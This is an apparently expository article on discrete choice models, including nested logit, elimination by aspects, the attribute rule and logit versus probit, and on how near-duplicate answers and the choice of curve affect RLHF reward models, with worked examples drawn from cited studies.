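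Suppose "car" has weight 1, "bus" has weight 0.9, and "red" and "blue" have weight 0.1 each. If only one bus is available, its weights add up to 1, the same as the car's, so people split evenly between them. With both buses available, the weights add up to 2.1. The person draws "car" 48% of the time and drives. They draw "bus" 43% of the time, which eliminates the car, and then choose a bus by colour. The rest of the time, they draw a colour first and take that bus. Together, the buses get 52%. Shifting enough weight from "bus" to the colours would raise this to the 59% in the nested logit example, so the bus example alone isn't enough to show which model is right.

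Nested logit and Tversky's model make different predictions if the red bus has everything the blue bus has, plus wifi, and nobody cares about colour. In Tversky's model, nobody picks the blue bus while the red bus is available, because the blue bus has no feature that the red one lacks. Nested logit always gives the blue bus some chance, 12% in the example above. In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' Zurich experiment, the students' behaviour was closer to what Tversky's model predicts on the pair in which one lottery dominated the other.

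### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues' attribute rule starts the same way, with the person drawing an attribute, but ends after one draw. The person then picks among the options that have the attribute. The probability of choosing option $s$ from menu $A$ is

$$P(s) = \sum_{x} \frac{w_x}{\sum_{y} w_y} \cdot \frac{\eta^x_s}{\sum_{t \in A} \eta^x_t}$$

where $w_x$ is the weight of attribute $x$, and the sums over $x$ and $y$ cover the attributes that at least one option on the menu has. The intensity $\eta^x_s$ is a whole number for how strongly option $s$ has attribute $x$, and in simple cases it is 1 or 0. If no two options share an attribute, this is the Boltzmann model.

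In one of Gul and colleagues' examples, "bus" has weight 3 and "train" has weight 2. Offered one bus and the train, people choose the bus 60% of the time. With three buses of different colours on the menu, they choose the train 40% of the time and each bus 20% of the time. The train is then the most popular single option, although people choose it less often than any bus in a two-way choice.

Their other example shows how the rule differs from Tversky's. Airline r flies to two cities, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. A traveller wants to visit each city half the time and doesn't care which airline they use. When r and s are available, the traveller takes r whenever they want the second city and half the time when they want the first, so they choose r 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, they choose r over t 75% of the time. When all three are available, they choose r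 50% of the time. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the two 75% figures, predicts 60%. Elimination by aspects can't approximate the traveller's choices, according to Gul and colleagues. In the simplest form of that model, s has no feature that r lacks, so the traveller would never fly with s while r was available.

The right prediction therefore depends on whether the extra feature still matters once the person has settled on the main one. Flights to the second city are useless to someone going to the first, but wifi is still useful to someone who has decided to take a bus. If "wifi" has weight 0.1, "bus" has weight 1 and all intensities are 0 or 1, the attribute rule predicts that commuters would pick the bus without wifi 45% of the time when both buses are available. The analyst can cut that to 8% by giving the bus with wifi an intensity of 10 for "bus" and the other bus an intensity of 1.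 This has much the same effect as a high $\beta_k$ in nested logit, and it adds another parameter to estimate.

### What the analyst has to know about the options

Nested logit requires the analyst to define the nests before fitting the model, and the *nlogit* command in the statistics package Stata requires a variable that defines them. The data then determine how strong the nests are. The transport researcher Bierlaire notes in his lecture slides, *Nested logit*, that each option belongs to exactly one nest, so an airline like r, which resembles s in one way and t in another, doesn't fit well in any nest. The cross-nested logit allows overlapping nests. But Gul and colleagues object that when this model is rewritten as a choice of group followed by a choice of option, the weights change with every menu, so they don't describe anything stable about the person.

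To use elimination by aspects, the analyst normally lists the features of every option and estimates their weights. The attribute rule doesn't, in principle, need such a list. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options, so the analyst can tell from choices which options a person treats as the same. Physical descriptions can't show this, because a commuter who loves red will not treat the red and blue buses as duplicates. With enough variety in the options and menus, the choices determine the attributes, their intensities, and their weights up to a common scale. This requires several options for each attribute that have only that attribute, and real datasets seldom contain them. With fewer options, different sets of attributes can fit the same choices, so the analyst still has to list the attributes.

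| Model | What the analyst supplies | How a wrong grouping shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | The nests, with each option in exactly one | The log ratio of two options in one nest moves when the menu changes, or the fitted μ/$\beta_k$ is above 1 |
| Elimination by aspects | The features of each option | People regularly pick an option that has no listed feature its rival lacks |
| Attribute rule | The attributes and intensities, or choices from a great many menus | Replacing an option with its supposed duplicate changes the probabilities of the others |

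Suppose choices follow the common-sense pattern, but the analyst wrongly groups the car with the blue bus, perhaps because they cost the same. Nested logit requires the ratio between the choice probabilities of two options in the same nest to be the same on every menu. But the car is as likely to be chosen as the blue bus when the red bus is missing, and twice as likely when the red bus is available, so the grouping is inconsistent with the data.

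A fitted ratio μ/$\beta_k$ of 1 means that the nest makes no difference. If the ratio is above 1, the model may no longer be a random utility model. For example, suppose the ratio is 2 and the car is ten times as likely to be chosen as a single bus, which gets 9%. Adding a second identical bus raises the nest's weight from 1 to 4, against the car's 10. Each bus then gets 14%, so the first bus's share has risen because a competitor was added. A fitted ratio above 1 usually means that the options in the nest are not really substitutes for each other.

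Sudano (2025), in *Categorize and randomize*, gives conditions for finding the groups from the choices. A set of options is a category if it passes two checks:

- The ratio of any two members' probabilities stays the same when options outside the set join or leave the menu.
- Once one member is on the menu, adding other members doesn't change the probability of any option outside the set.

Sudano proves that if a set of two or more options, but not the whole collection, passes both checks, the person's choices are the same as if they first chose a category and then an item inside it. The two buses pass if the car's probability stays at exactly 50%. They fail in the nested logit example, where adding the second bus lowers the car's probability from 50% to 41%, so Sudano's categories suit near-perfect duplicates better than options that are merely similar. The checks also require data on choices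 from every menu, and ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. An analyst would therefore guess the groups from the options' descriptions and use the checks on a few menus where the guess matters most.

### When a new option makes another more popular

Nested logit with ratios up to 1, elimination by aspects and the attribute rule are all random utility models, or equivalent to one, so they all obey Regularity. This means a new option can't make an old one more popular. Suppose the person draws a total for every option and picks a from a menu that includes c. Then a has the highest total, and it would still have the highest total without c. Every draw that makes the person pick a from the larger menu also makes them pick a from the smaller one, so a's probability can't be higher on the larger menu.

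Marketing researchers have reported choices that break this rule. The best-known case is the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto described in 1982. In Sudano's example, car a has better quality than car b but is less economical. The dealer then adds car d, which is worse than car a in both quality and price. Hardly anyone wants car d, but more people now choose car a. In the related compromise effect, the dealer instead adds a car with superb quality and very poor economy, and car a becomes more popular because it is now in the middle.

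Similarity and attraction both change the log ratio, often in opposite directions. A duplicate takes most of its share from the option it resembles, whereas a decoy increases that option's share. A rise in a's probability relative to b's doesn't prove attraction, because a new option that resembles b would also cause it. A rise in a's own probability is the clear sign of attraction. When both effects occur, they can partly cancel, so the log ratio may hardly change.

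In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the attraction effect mainly when every quality of a product was given as a number, such as a durability score of 7.2. The effect typically vanished when people saw a photograph of a hotel room or tasted a drink. An analyst whose data come from tables of specifications should therefore test for it by adding a decoy to some menus. For most other choices, duplicate options are more likely to be a problem.

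Models that allow the attraction effect lose some of what makes random utility models useful. Sudano's model places no restrictions on choices within a category, so a decoy can raise the probability of choosing another option in its category, but the model can't predict choices from an untested menu in that category. Gul and colleagues suggest letting some attributes have negative weight. Suppose car a has "quality" with weight 4 and "expensive" with weight −1, while car b has "economical" with weight 3. Each car is chosen 50% of the time. Now add an expensive decoy whose only other attribute has weight 0.6. The decoy and car a split the −1 equally, and a rises to 53%, while b falls to 45% and the decoy gets under 2%. Gul and colleagues left the analysis of negative weights for future work. Anyone using them has to check that no option gets a negative probability, as the decoy would here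 if its other attribute had a weight below 0.5.

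## Near-duplicate answers in training from human comparisons

The bus example has one duplicate, which the analyst can see. Text has many more, because the same answer can be worded in countless ways. The answers that people compare for RLHF usually come from a language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a model tends to give a few main answers to a question, each with many variations in wording, order and length. The number of versions of each answer in the training data depends on how developers sample and filter the model's output, and may have little to do with what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find and merge.

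### Dog, cat and feline

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a program that guesses a person's favourite pet, in a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers. "Cat" and "feline" are duplicates, like the two buses, so when both are offered alongside "dog", people should still choose "dog" 50% of the time, but the Boltzmann model lowers this to a third.

Each person here has a fixed favourite, and choices vary because people's favourites differ. Xu and colleagues say that human preferences for text violate IIA, referring to the choice probabilities of a person drawn at random from the population.

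Near-duplicate answers cause errors when a program infers rewards from human choices. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to a question and 40% prefer another, and every menu contains two wordings of the first answer and one of the second. If the first group splits evenly between the two wordings, each wording gets 30% of the choices and the second answer gets 40%. With β = 1, a reward model fitted to these choices gives the second answer a reward 0.29 higher than either wording of the first, since ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. With only one wording of each answer, the same raters would split 60 to 40, and the model would put the first answer ahead by 0.41.

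So an answer loses reward by appearing too often. Let $q$ be the share of the language model's output that gives the majority's answer, and let $n$ be the number of answers on a menu. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model ranks the majority's answer below the minority's if the share of people who prefer it is less than

$$F(q) = \frac{q - q^n}{1 - q^n - (1-q)^n}$$

F is the average share of the menu that the majority's answer takes up, counting only menus that contain both answers. With pairs, F is always one half, so the majority's answer always wins. With three answers, F is (1 + q)/3, where q is how often the language model gives the majority's answer, so an answer that 60% of people prefer loses if the model gives it more than 80% of the time. With four answers, it loses if the model gives it more than about 68% of the time. On very long menus, F is close to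 q, so the majority's answer loses when the model gives it more often than people prefer it.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of people preferred the answer that the original model gave 80% of the time. After training on pairs, the model gave that answer almost every time, but after training on larger menus, it almost always gave the answer the minority preferred. The shifts are this extreme because, in these simulations, the penalty for moving away from the original model matters less as the data grow. With a fixed penalty, training on larger menus would move the model less far, but still toward the minority's answer.

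They also tested the effect on real text, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each menu had one answer from each model, the trained reward model agreed with the raters on about 70% of test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model agreed with them on less than half of the test pairs and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. This happened because GPT-3.5's answer got about 30% of the choices, while each GPT-4 answer got only about 23%.

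The raters were simulated, the main test used one question, and the menus were deliberately unbalanced. Real menus may be more balanced, but some products do collect this kind of data. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a support worker, who sends one.

They suggest that converting each choice from a larger menu into several paired comparisons might give more robust results, though they didn't test this. The simplest conversion doesn't help. Suppose 100 raters each pick one answer from the four, and we count each pick as a win over the three answers left behind. The 30 raters who pick the short answer give it 90 wins over long ones, and the other 70 give the long answers 70 wins over it. The short answer therefore wins 90 of its 160 comparisons with long answers, and its reward is too high by exactly as much as before. Full rankings fix the problem, because the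 70 raters who like long answers would rank all three above the short one, giving the long answers 210 wins to the short answer's 90.

### Which training methods go wrong

Xu and colleagues analyse four training methods. The standard one trains a reward model and then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses how much training has raised an answer's probability as the reward for that answer. Both methods have the problem with near-duplicates only when people choose from three or more answers at a time.

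Two other methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model give each answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the logarithm of the answer's probability as its reward. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, training makes each wording of it 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If both answers have ten wordings, the model correctly gives the first 60% of the time. But if the second has 100 wordings, the model gives the first only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable than the other by some margin, and it fails in the same way. DPO avoids this because it compares each wording's probability with its original probability, which is already low when an answer has many wordings.

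Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten, so a model could give the long answer even if most people prefer the short one.

| Training method | Raters compare two answers | Raters pick from three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then optimization | Ranks the majority's answer first | Ranks the minority's answer first if the majority's share is below F(q) |
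| DPO | Same as above | Same as above |
| Inclusive learning | Drifts to the answer with far more wordings | Same failure |
| SLiC | Same as inclusive learning | Xu and colleagues define it only for pairs |

These results assume two groups of people, each indifferent between different wordings of its favourite answer. With more groups, pairs are no longer safe.

### Robustness to approximate clones

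Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt a requirement from voting theory, in which adding a near-copy of one candidate should not change who wins. Suppose a training method learns rewards $r$ from comparisons among a set of answers $M$. We add an answer $x'$ that lies within a distance ε of some answer $x$ in $M$, and the method learns new rewards $r'$. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every $M$ and every tolerance δ > 0, there is an ε small enough that

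$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r(y) - r'(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } y \in M.$$

In other words, the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original, and no other reward changes much. For text, the distance between two answers could be the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The definition also assumes enough data that each answer's win rates match those in the whole population.

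The standard method fails this test. It chooses rewards by regularized maximum likelihood, which minimizes

$$-\sum_{x, y} p(x \succ y)\,\ln\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$$

where $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$. The second term stops the rewards from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer's average win rate in the data equals the average win rate that the model predicts for it, plus $\lambda r(x)$. The method therefore ranks answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. An answer's average win rate depends on its opponents, and a copy changes the mix of opponents.

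In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, 40% of people rank three answers a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. Each person follows the Boltzmann model and chooses each answer over the next one in their ranking ten times out of eleven.

| Answer | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 2.04 |
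| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy is another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to, so b takes first place. This happens with paired comparisons only, even though each person fits the Boltzmann model perfectly. It requires disagreement between people. If all the raters had the same rewards and followed the Boltzmann model, a copy would affect the result only through the regularization term.

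### Giving crowded answers less weight

Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving each answer a weight, equal to the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth answer close to the third, the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its neighbour get 0.025 and 0.395, which add up to about the weight the third answer had alone.

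In the example with a, b and c, the two copies of c would split its weight equally. Each win rate against a copy then counts half as much, a's total returns to 1.59, and a stays ahead of b. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each person's reward changes only gradually as an answer changes.

To test this on text, they asked gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris about romance, art or food, and then to play raters with different tastes. Forty percent of the raters preferred romance, then art, then food, and the other two groups had the same tastes as in the counterexample. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, the second of which also included descriptions of restaurants, which are similar to those about food. With the standard method, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward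 from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same.

The test has the same cycle of tastes as the counterexample, so it shows that the effect can persist with a neural network and real text, but not how often it occurs. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model asked just to describe Paris might mix the topics. Their proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, whereas in RLHF each answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers so that each group has enough data.

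The weights also depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the space of possible answers, all of which someone has to choose. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method moves the problem from finding duplicates to deciding when two answers count as close. Another drawback is that an answer unlike any other gets a large weight, even if it is unusual only because it is garbled.

### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

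Xu and colleagues object that RLHF assumes IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that RLHF violates IIA. Both are right, because they use "IIA" for different conditions.

Luce's condition is about choice probabilities, so whether it holds is a question about how people behave.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition applies to rules for combining many people's rankings into one. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Because it constrains the combining rule, an individual's choices can't satisfy or violate it.

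In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, while Carla, Dario and Eve prefer blue to red. RLHF gives blue the higher reward. Then green joins the options, and everyone ranks it just below red:

| Rank | Ana and Bob | Carla, Dario and Eve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Red | Blue |
| 2nd | Green | Red |
| 3rd | Blue | Green |

Red now wins seven of its comparisons, five against green and two against blue. Blue wins six, three against each of the others. RLHF therefore gives red the higher reward. This looks like the attraction effect, but the fitting method causes it, since nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

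A fitted reward model always satisfies Luce's condition, because it gives each answer one reward whatever else is on the menu. But the rewards it learns depend on which other answers are in the training data, and that breaks Arrow's condition. An analyst can test Luce's condition by changing the menus that people see, and Arrow's by removing all comparisons involving one answer from the existing data, fitting the rewards again and checking whether two other answers have swapped places.

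Red still wins under the weighted method, even though green is only a slightly worse version of red. Suppose red and green each get a quarter of the weight and blue gets half. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, red's weighted win rate is 57.5% and blue's is 55%. The proof of robustness doesn't apply because it assumes that people choose almost evenly between near-copies, whereas everyone prefers red to green. The same could happen with two copies of an answer when one has an obvious typo.

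Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. In the example, the lottery always gives blue, because blue beats both of the others. They show that the lottery meets a probabilistic form of Arrow's condition and isn't affected by exact copies. But Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change it, however close they are to the original.

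### Learning which answers are alike

The weighted method and nested logit both need someone to decide in advance which answers are alike; in nested logit, the analyst does this by drawing up the nests. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask whether a model can learn these similarities from people's choices instead. They use the correlated probit, a random utility model with normally distributed errors that can be correlated between any two options. If "cat" and "feline" have highly correlated errors, someone who likes one will usually like the other.

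They prove that paired comparisons can't determine the correlations, even with unlimited data. In their simplest case, all the options have the same average reward, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations. More generally, paired comparisons supply too few numbers to determine the model's unknowns. With three options, the model has two differences in average reward and three variances of differences. Fixing the arbitrary scale removes one of these, which leaves four unknowns, but the pairs supply only three percentages.

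Pairwise comparisons can still give some evidence that two options are similar. For example, wifi on the red bus affects people's choices much more when the alternative is the blue bus than when it is the car. But this works only because the wifi makes one bus slightly better. If two answers are equally good, people will split evenly between them, just as they might between two answers that have nothing in common.

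Three-way choices supply the missing information. For "dog", "cat" and "feline" with equal average rewards, independent errors give "dog" a third of the choices. A correlation of 0.9 between "cat" and "feline" raises that to about 45%, and a perfect correlation to 50%. In general, if $j$ beats $k$, then either $j$ is the best of the three or $i$ is above both, so

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

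Choices from pairs and from sets of three together give the frequency of each full ranking of three options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these frequencies determine all the average rewards and correlations, apart from a shift and a scale that no choice data can determine. Three-way menus are therefore harmful for fitting the Boltzmann model but useful for fitting a correlated probit.

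Their method needs a lot of data. Estimating every parameter for $n$ options to within ε takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ three-way rankings, and they prove that no method can do much better. For 100 options and ε = 0.1, that is about a million rankings, ignoring constants and a term that grows very quickly if some rankings are rare.

They tested the model on people's rankings of sushi and their ratings of jokes and films. The model saw how a person ranked four items and had to predict which of two others they preferred. In simulated data with strong correlations and equal average rewards, the probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, whereas the logit and the probit trained on pairs did no better than chance. Real data gave much smaller gains:

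| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, where everyone ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59% | 55% | 59% |

Across the sixteen versions of the datasets, training on best-of-three choices improved the probit's median accuracy by one to five percentage points over training on pairs. But the probit trained this way beat the logit in only one version, by two points. It tied with the logit in fourteen versions and was one point worse in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over the logit modest and attribute this to the strong average differences in popularity in these datasets. None of the datasets contained chatbot answers.

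The correlations mattered more in choosing a menu. The logit's two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and tuna, the two items with the highest average reward. The best-of-three probit's menu had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Many people love sea urchin and many dislike it, and those who love it tend not to be fans of tuna. With menus of two and three items, more people in the test group found their favourite on the probit's menu than on the logit's.

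Best-of-three questions may therefore be worthwhile for a system that shows people several answers, but these results give little reason to replace the logit with a correlated probit for a system that gives only one. Paired comparisons with a check for near-duplicates are simpler, and they avoid the reversals that Xu and colleagues found with larger menus.

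## Choosing between logit and probit for paired comparisons

A model of paired comparisons needs a curve that turns a gap in reward into a probability. The usual choices are the normal curve (probit), from Thurstone's 1927 model, and the logistic curve (logit), from the Bradley-Terry model. The two give nearly the same probabilities for most pairs, but they differ in how often they predict a much worse option will win.

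### The two formulas

Thurstone called his model the law of comparative judgment. An option's impression is its reward plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such impressions is itself normal, so the chance that A makes the stronger one is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Thurstone listed several simpler cases. Case V, with equal σ and independent errors, is the probit model:

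$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure with a different curve:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(r_A - r_B))}$$

If an impression is the sum of many small, independent signals, its error will be roughly normal, which gives the probit. If it is the strongest of many signals, its error will be roughly Gumbel, and the difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the logit. It is hard to say which better describes a rater comparing two chatbot answers.

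### Close in the middle, far apart in the tails

The logit and probit curves use different units, so we have to put them on the same scale to compare them. If β = 1, dividing the reward gap by 1.7 before applying Φ keeps the curves within one percentage point of each other at every gap. At a gap of 1, the better option wins 73% of the time under the logit and 72% under the probit. The table shows how often the worse option wins.

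| Reward gap | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

Once the utility gap between two options is large, each extra unit makes an upset (a choice of the lower-utility option) about 2.7 times rarer under the logit. Under the probit, this factor keeps growing, because the logarithm of the upset probability falls roughly with the square of the gap. Going from a gap of 4 to 6 makes upsets 7 times rarer under the logit and 45 times rarer under the probit.

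The curves also disagree when we use them to infer a utility gap from a win rate. If an answer wins 399 of 400 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 6 with the logit and about 4.8 with the probit.

### What one surprising answer does to the fit

If the fitted rewards put A ahead of B by 6 and a rater then picks B, fitting either model to the new answer narrows the gap. The slope of the log-likelihood measures how strongly the answer does so. This slope never exceeds 1 under the logit, but under the probit it grows with the gap, reaching about 2.2 at a gap of 6 and 3.6 at a gap of 10.

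The effect on the fit is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the other data limit how far one answer can move it. Suppose A beats B in 95 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 95 of 100, and a single rater then compares A with C and picks C. Before that last answer, both models put A's chance of beating B at 95%. Afterwards, the logit puts it at 94.0% and the probit at 93.4%, so one odd answer out of 201 moves the probit estimate about one and a half times as far. Neither curve models accidental errors well, though.

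### How much data it takes to tell them apart

Either curve can fit any single win rate exactly, so only the way win rates combine can distinguish them. With the two 75% win rates used earlier, the logit and probit predictions for the third pair differ by only about one percentage point. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires nearly 10,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs. If the two win rates are 90% instead, the logit predicts 98.8% for the third pair and the probit predicts 99.5%, and about 1,400 comparisons of each pair are enough. Lopsided pairs are more informative, but slips also distort them most.

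Statisticians have designed formal tests for choosing between the two models, including one by Chambers and Cox in 1967. Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, says such tests are only modestly effective and need relatively large samples.

Even a large dataset may not show whether logit or probit fits better, because win rates can differ from a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the shape of its curve. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between two models' answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes and found that comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied. For example, a predicted win rate of 70% would become 76%. Thurstone's general formula can explain this, because related models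 have correlated errors, which make its denominator smaller. The difference of six percentage points is much larger than the one point that separates logit from probit in this range.

### Menus of three or more

The choice of curve matters more when people choose from longer menus, because the small chances of picking each bad option add up. Suppose a menu has one good answer and 50 bad ones, each 4 units worse. Against any one bad answer, the good answer wins 98.2% of the time under the logit and 99.1% under the probit. On the full menu, people pick the good answer 52% of the time under the logit and 84% under the probit, even if all the errors are independent. An analyst who fits either model to pairs and then predicts choices from long menus relies heavily on the tail of the error distribution, which the pairs may hardly have tested.

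Independent normal errors also break IIA, though only slightly. The logit has a simple formula for any menu, whereas the probit requires numerical integration when there are more than two options.

### Practical reasons for each

Convenience is the main argument for the logit. The training loss for a pair is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

and its slope is simply the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. Φ has no such formula, and a naive calculation rounds the probability of a big upset to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Software can avoid this with special approximations, and both losses are convex in the rewards, so the difference is a nuisance more than an obstacle. The Bradley-Terry version is the canonical way to train a reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

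The second argument for logit is fit. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says the logistic distribution usually fits real comparisons better than the normal, partly because it has heavier tails. That is plausible if people occasionally make large errors, but it is a claim about how often upsets happen, which an analyst can check on lopsided pairs. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, regard both models as among the most accurate when the options are close in reward.

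The probit's advantage is that it combines exactly with normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards. If our estimate of the gap has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average probability that A wins is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + s^2}}\right)$$

Under the probit with σ√2 = 1.7, a utility gap of exactly 2 gives the better option an 88% chance of winning. If the gap is estimated at 2 with a standard deviation of 1.7, averaging over that uncertainty lowers the chance to 80%. The logit has no exact formula for this average.

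This is useful for a system that chooses which comparison to ask for next. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses the probit to help people find the language model that suits them best. Its program keeps a joint normal distribution over how much a user likes each model, and repeatedly shows the user answers from two models that seem promising or that it is uncertain about. The step from uncertain rewards to a predicted choice is exact, but the normal distribution is an approximation, because the exact distribution stops being normal once the program has taken the user's choices into account.

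### When the curve changes the ranking

If raters compare the same pairs many times, the choice between logit and probit doesn't affect which item in a pair comes out ahead. When the errors are independent and share one distribution, the item with the higher reward wins more than half the time, whatever the distribution.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, turn this into a method. They assume that the error distribution is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. The normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions all qualify. They prove that an item ahead by ε must win a share of comparisons of at least

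$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\min\left\{\frac{2}{3},\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right\}$$

where $V$ is an upper limit on the variance of the errors. With the Gumbel errors of a logit at β = 1, a gap of 1 guarantees a win rate of at least 66%, and the true figure is 73%. Their program asks people to rank the same items again and again until it knows every pair's win rate precisely enough to detect such a lead. With high probability, the resulting ranking is wrong only for items less than ε apart.

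The program needs the limit $V$ but not the error distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the number of rankings it requires grows roughly with $V/\varepsilon^2$. The task is harder if people name only their favourite, because items that seldom win provide little information.

Reward models for chatbots don't have this kind of data, since raters usually compare each answer only once. Their rankings depend on combining different comparisons, and the curve determines how to combine them. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons, B beats D in 90 of 100, D beats C in 90 of 100, and nobody compares A with B.

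| | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.60 | 4.39 | A, 55% of the time |
| Probit, on the same scale | 3.95 | 4.36 | B, 59% of the time |

The logit and probit rank A and B in opposite orders on the same data. This reversal is fragile, because if A had lost one more comparison to C, the logit would also have put B first. When raters compare every pair equally often, an analyst can avoid the problem by ranking the items by number of wins, but *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) notes that unbalanced comparisons have no natural ranking.

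Fitting the wrong curve still produces a score for every item. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when preferences are weak, the differences between these scores match the true log-odds as closely as possible, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. If the noise differs between pairs, the scores can rank a worse item above a better one.

So far, changing the curve has had little effect on real rankings. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a correction with four to six extra parameters, which roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. When they applied the correction to new releases without refitting it, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small for their test to confirm.

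*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the data. The method first fits ratings with the logistic curve, then replaces that curve with the non-decreasing curve that best fits the results, and can repeat both steps. Yamasaki tested it on simulated matches with heavy-tailed errors and on real results from football, baseball and tennis. It predicted wins better in many cases, most consistently in tennis, which had 457 players. Its rankings also agreed better with unseen results. In simulations with 50 players and plenty of matches, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.790 to 0.802.

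Yamasaki attributes the better rankings to ties between players in cases where the data were too thin to decide. The version that did best in most of the simulations kept the logit's ratings and changed only the curve, which can produce a tie between two players but can't reverse them, so reordering was not the main reason for the improvement. Further rounds of fitting often made predictions worse through overfitting. The new curve can also assign a probability of zero to something that later happens, so the usual log-likelihood can't always be used to score it.

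### Reward models without the logistic assumption

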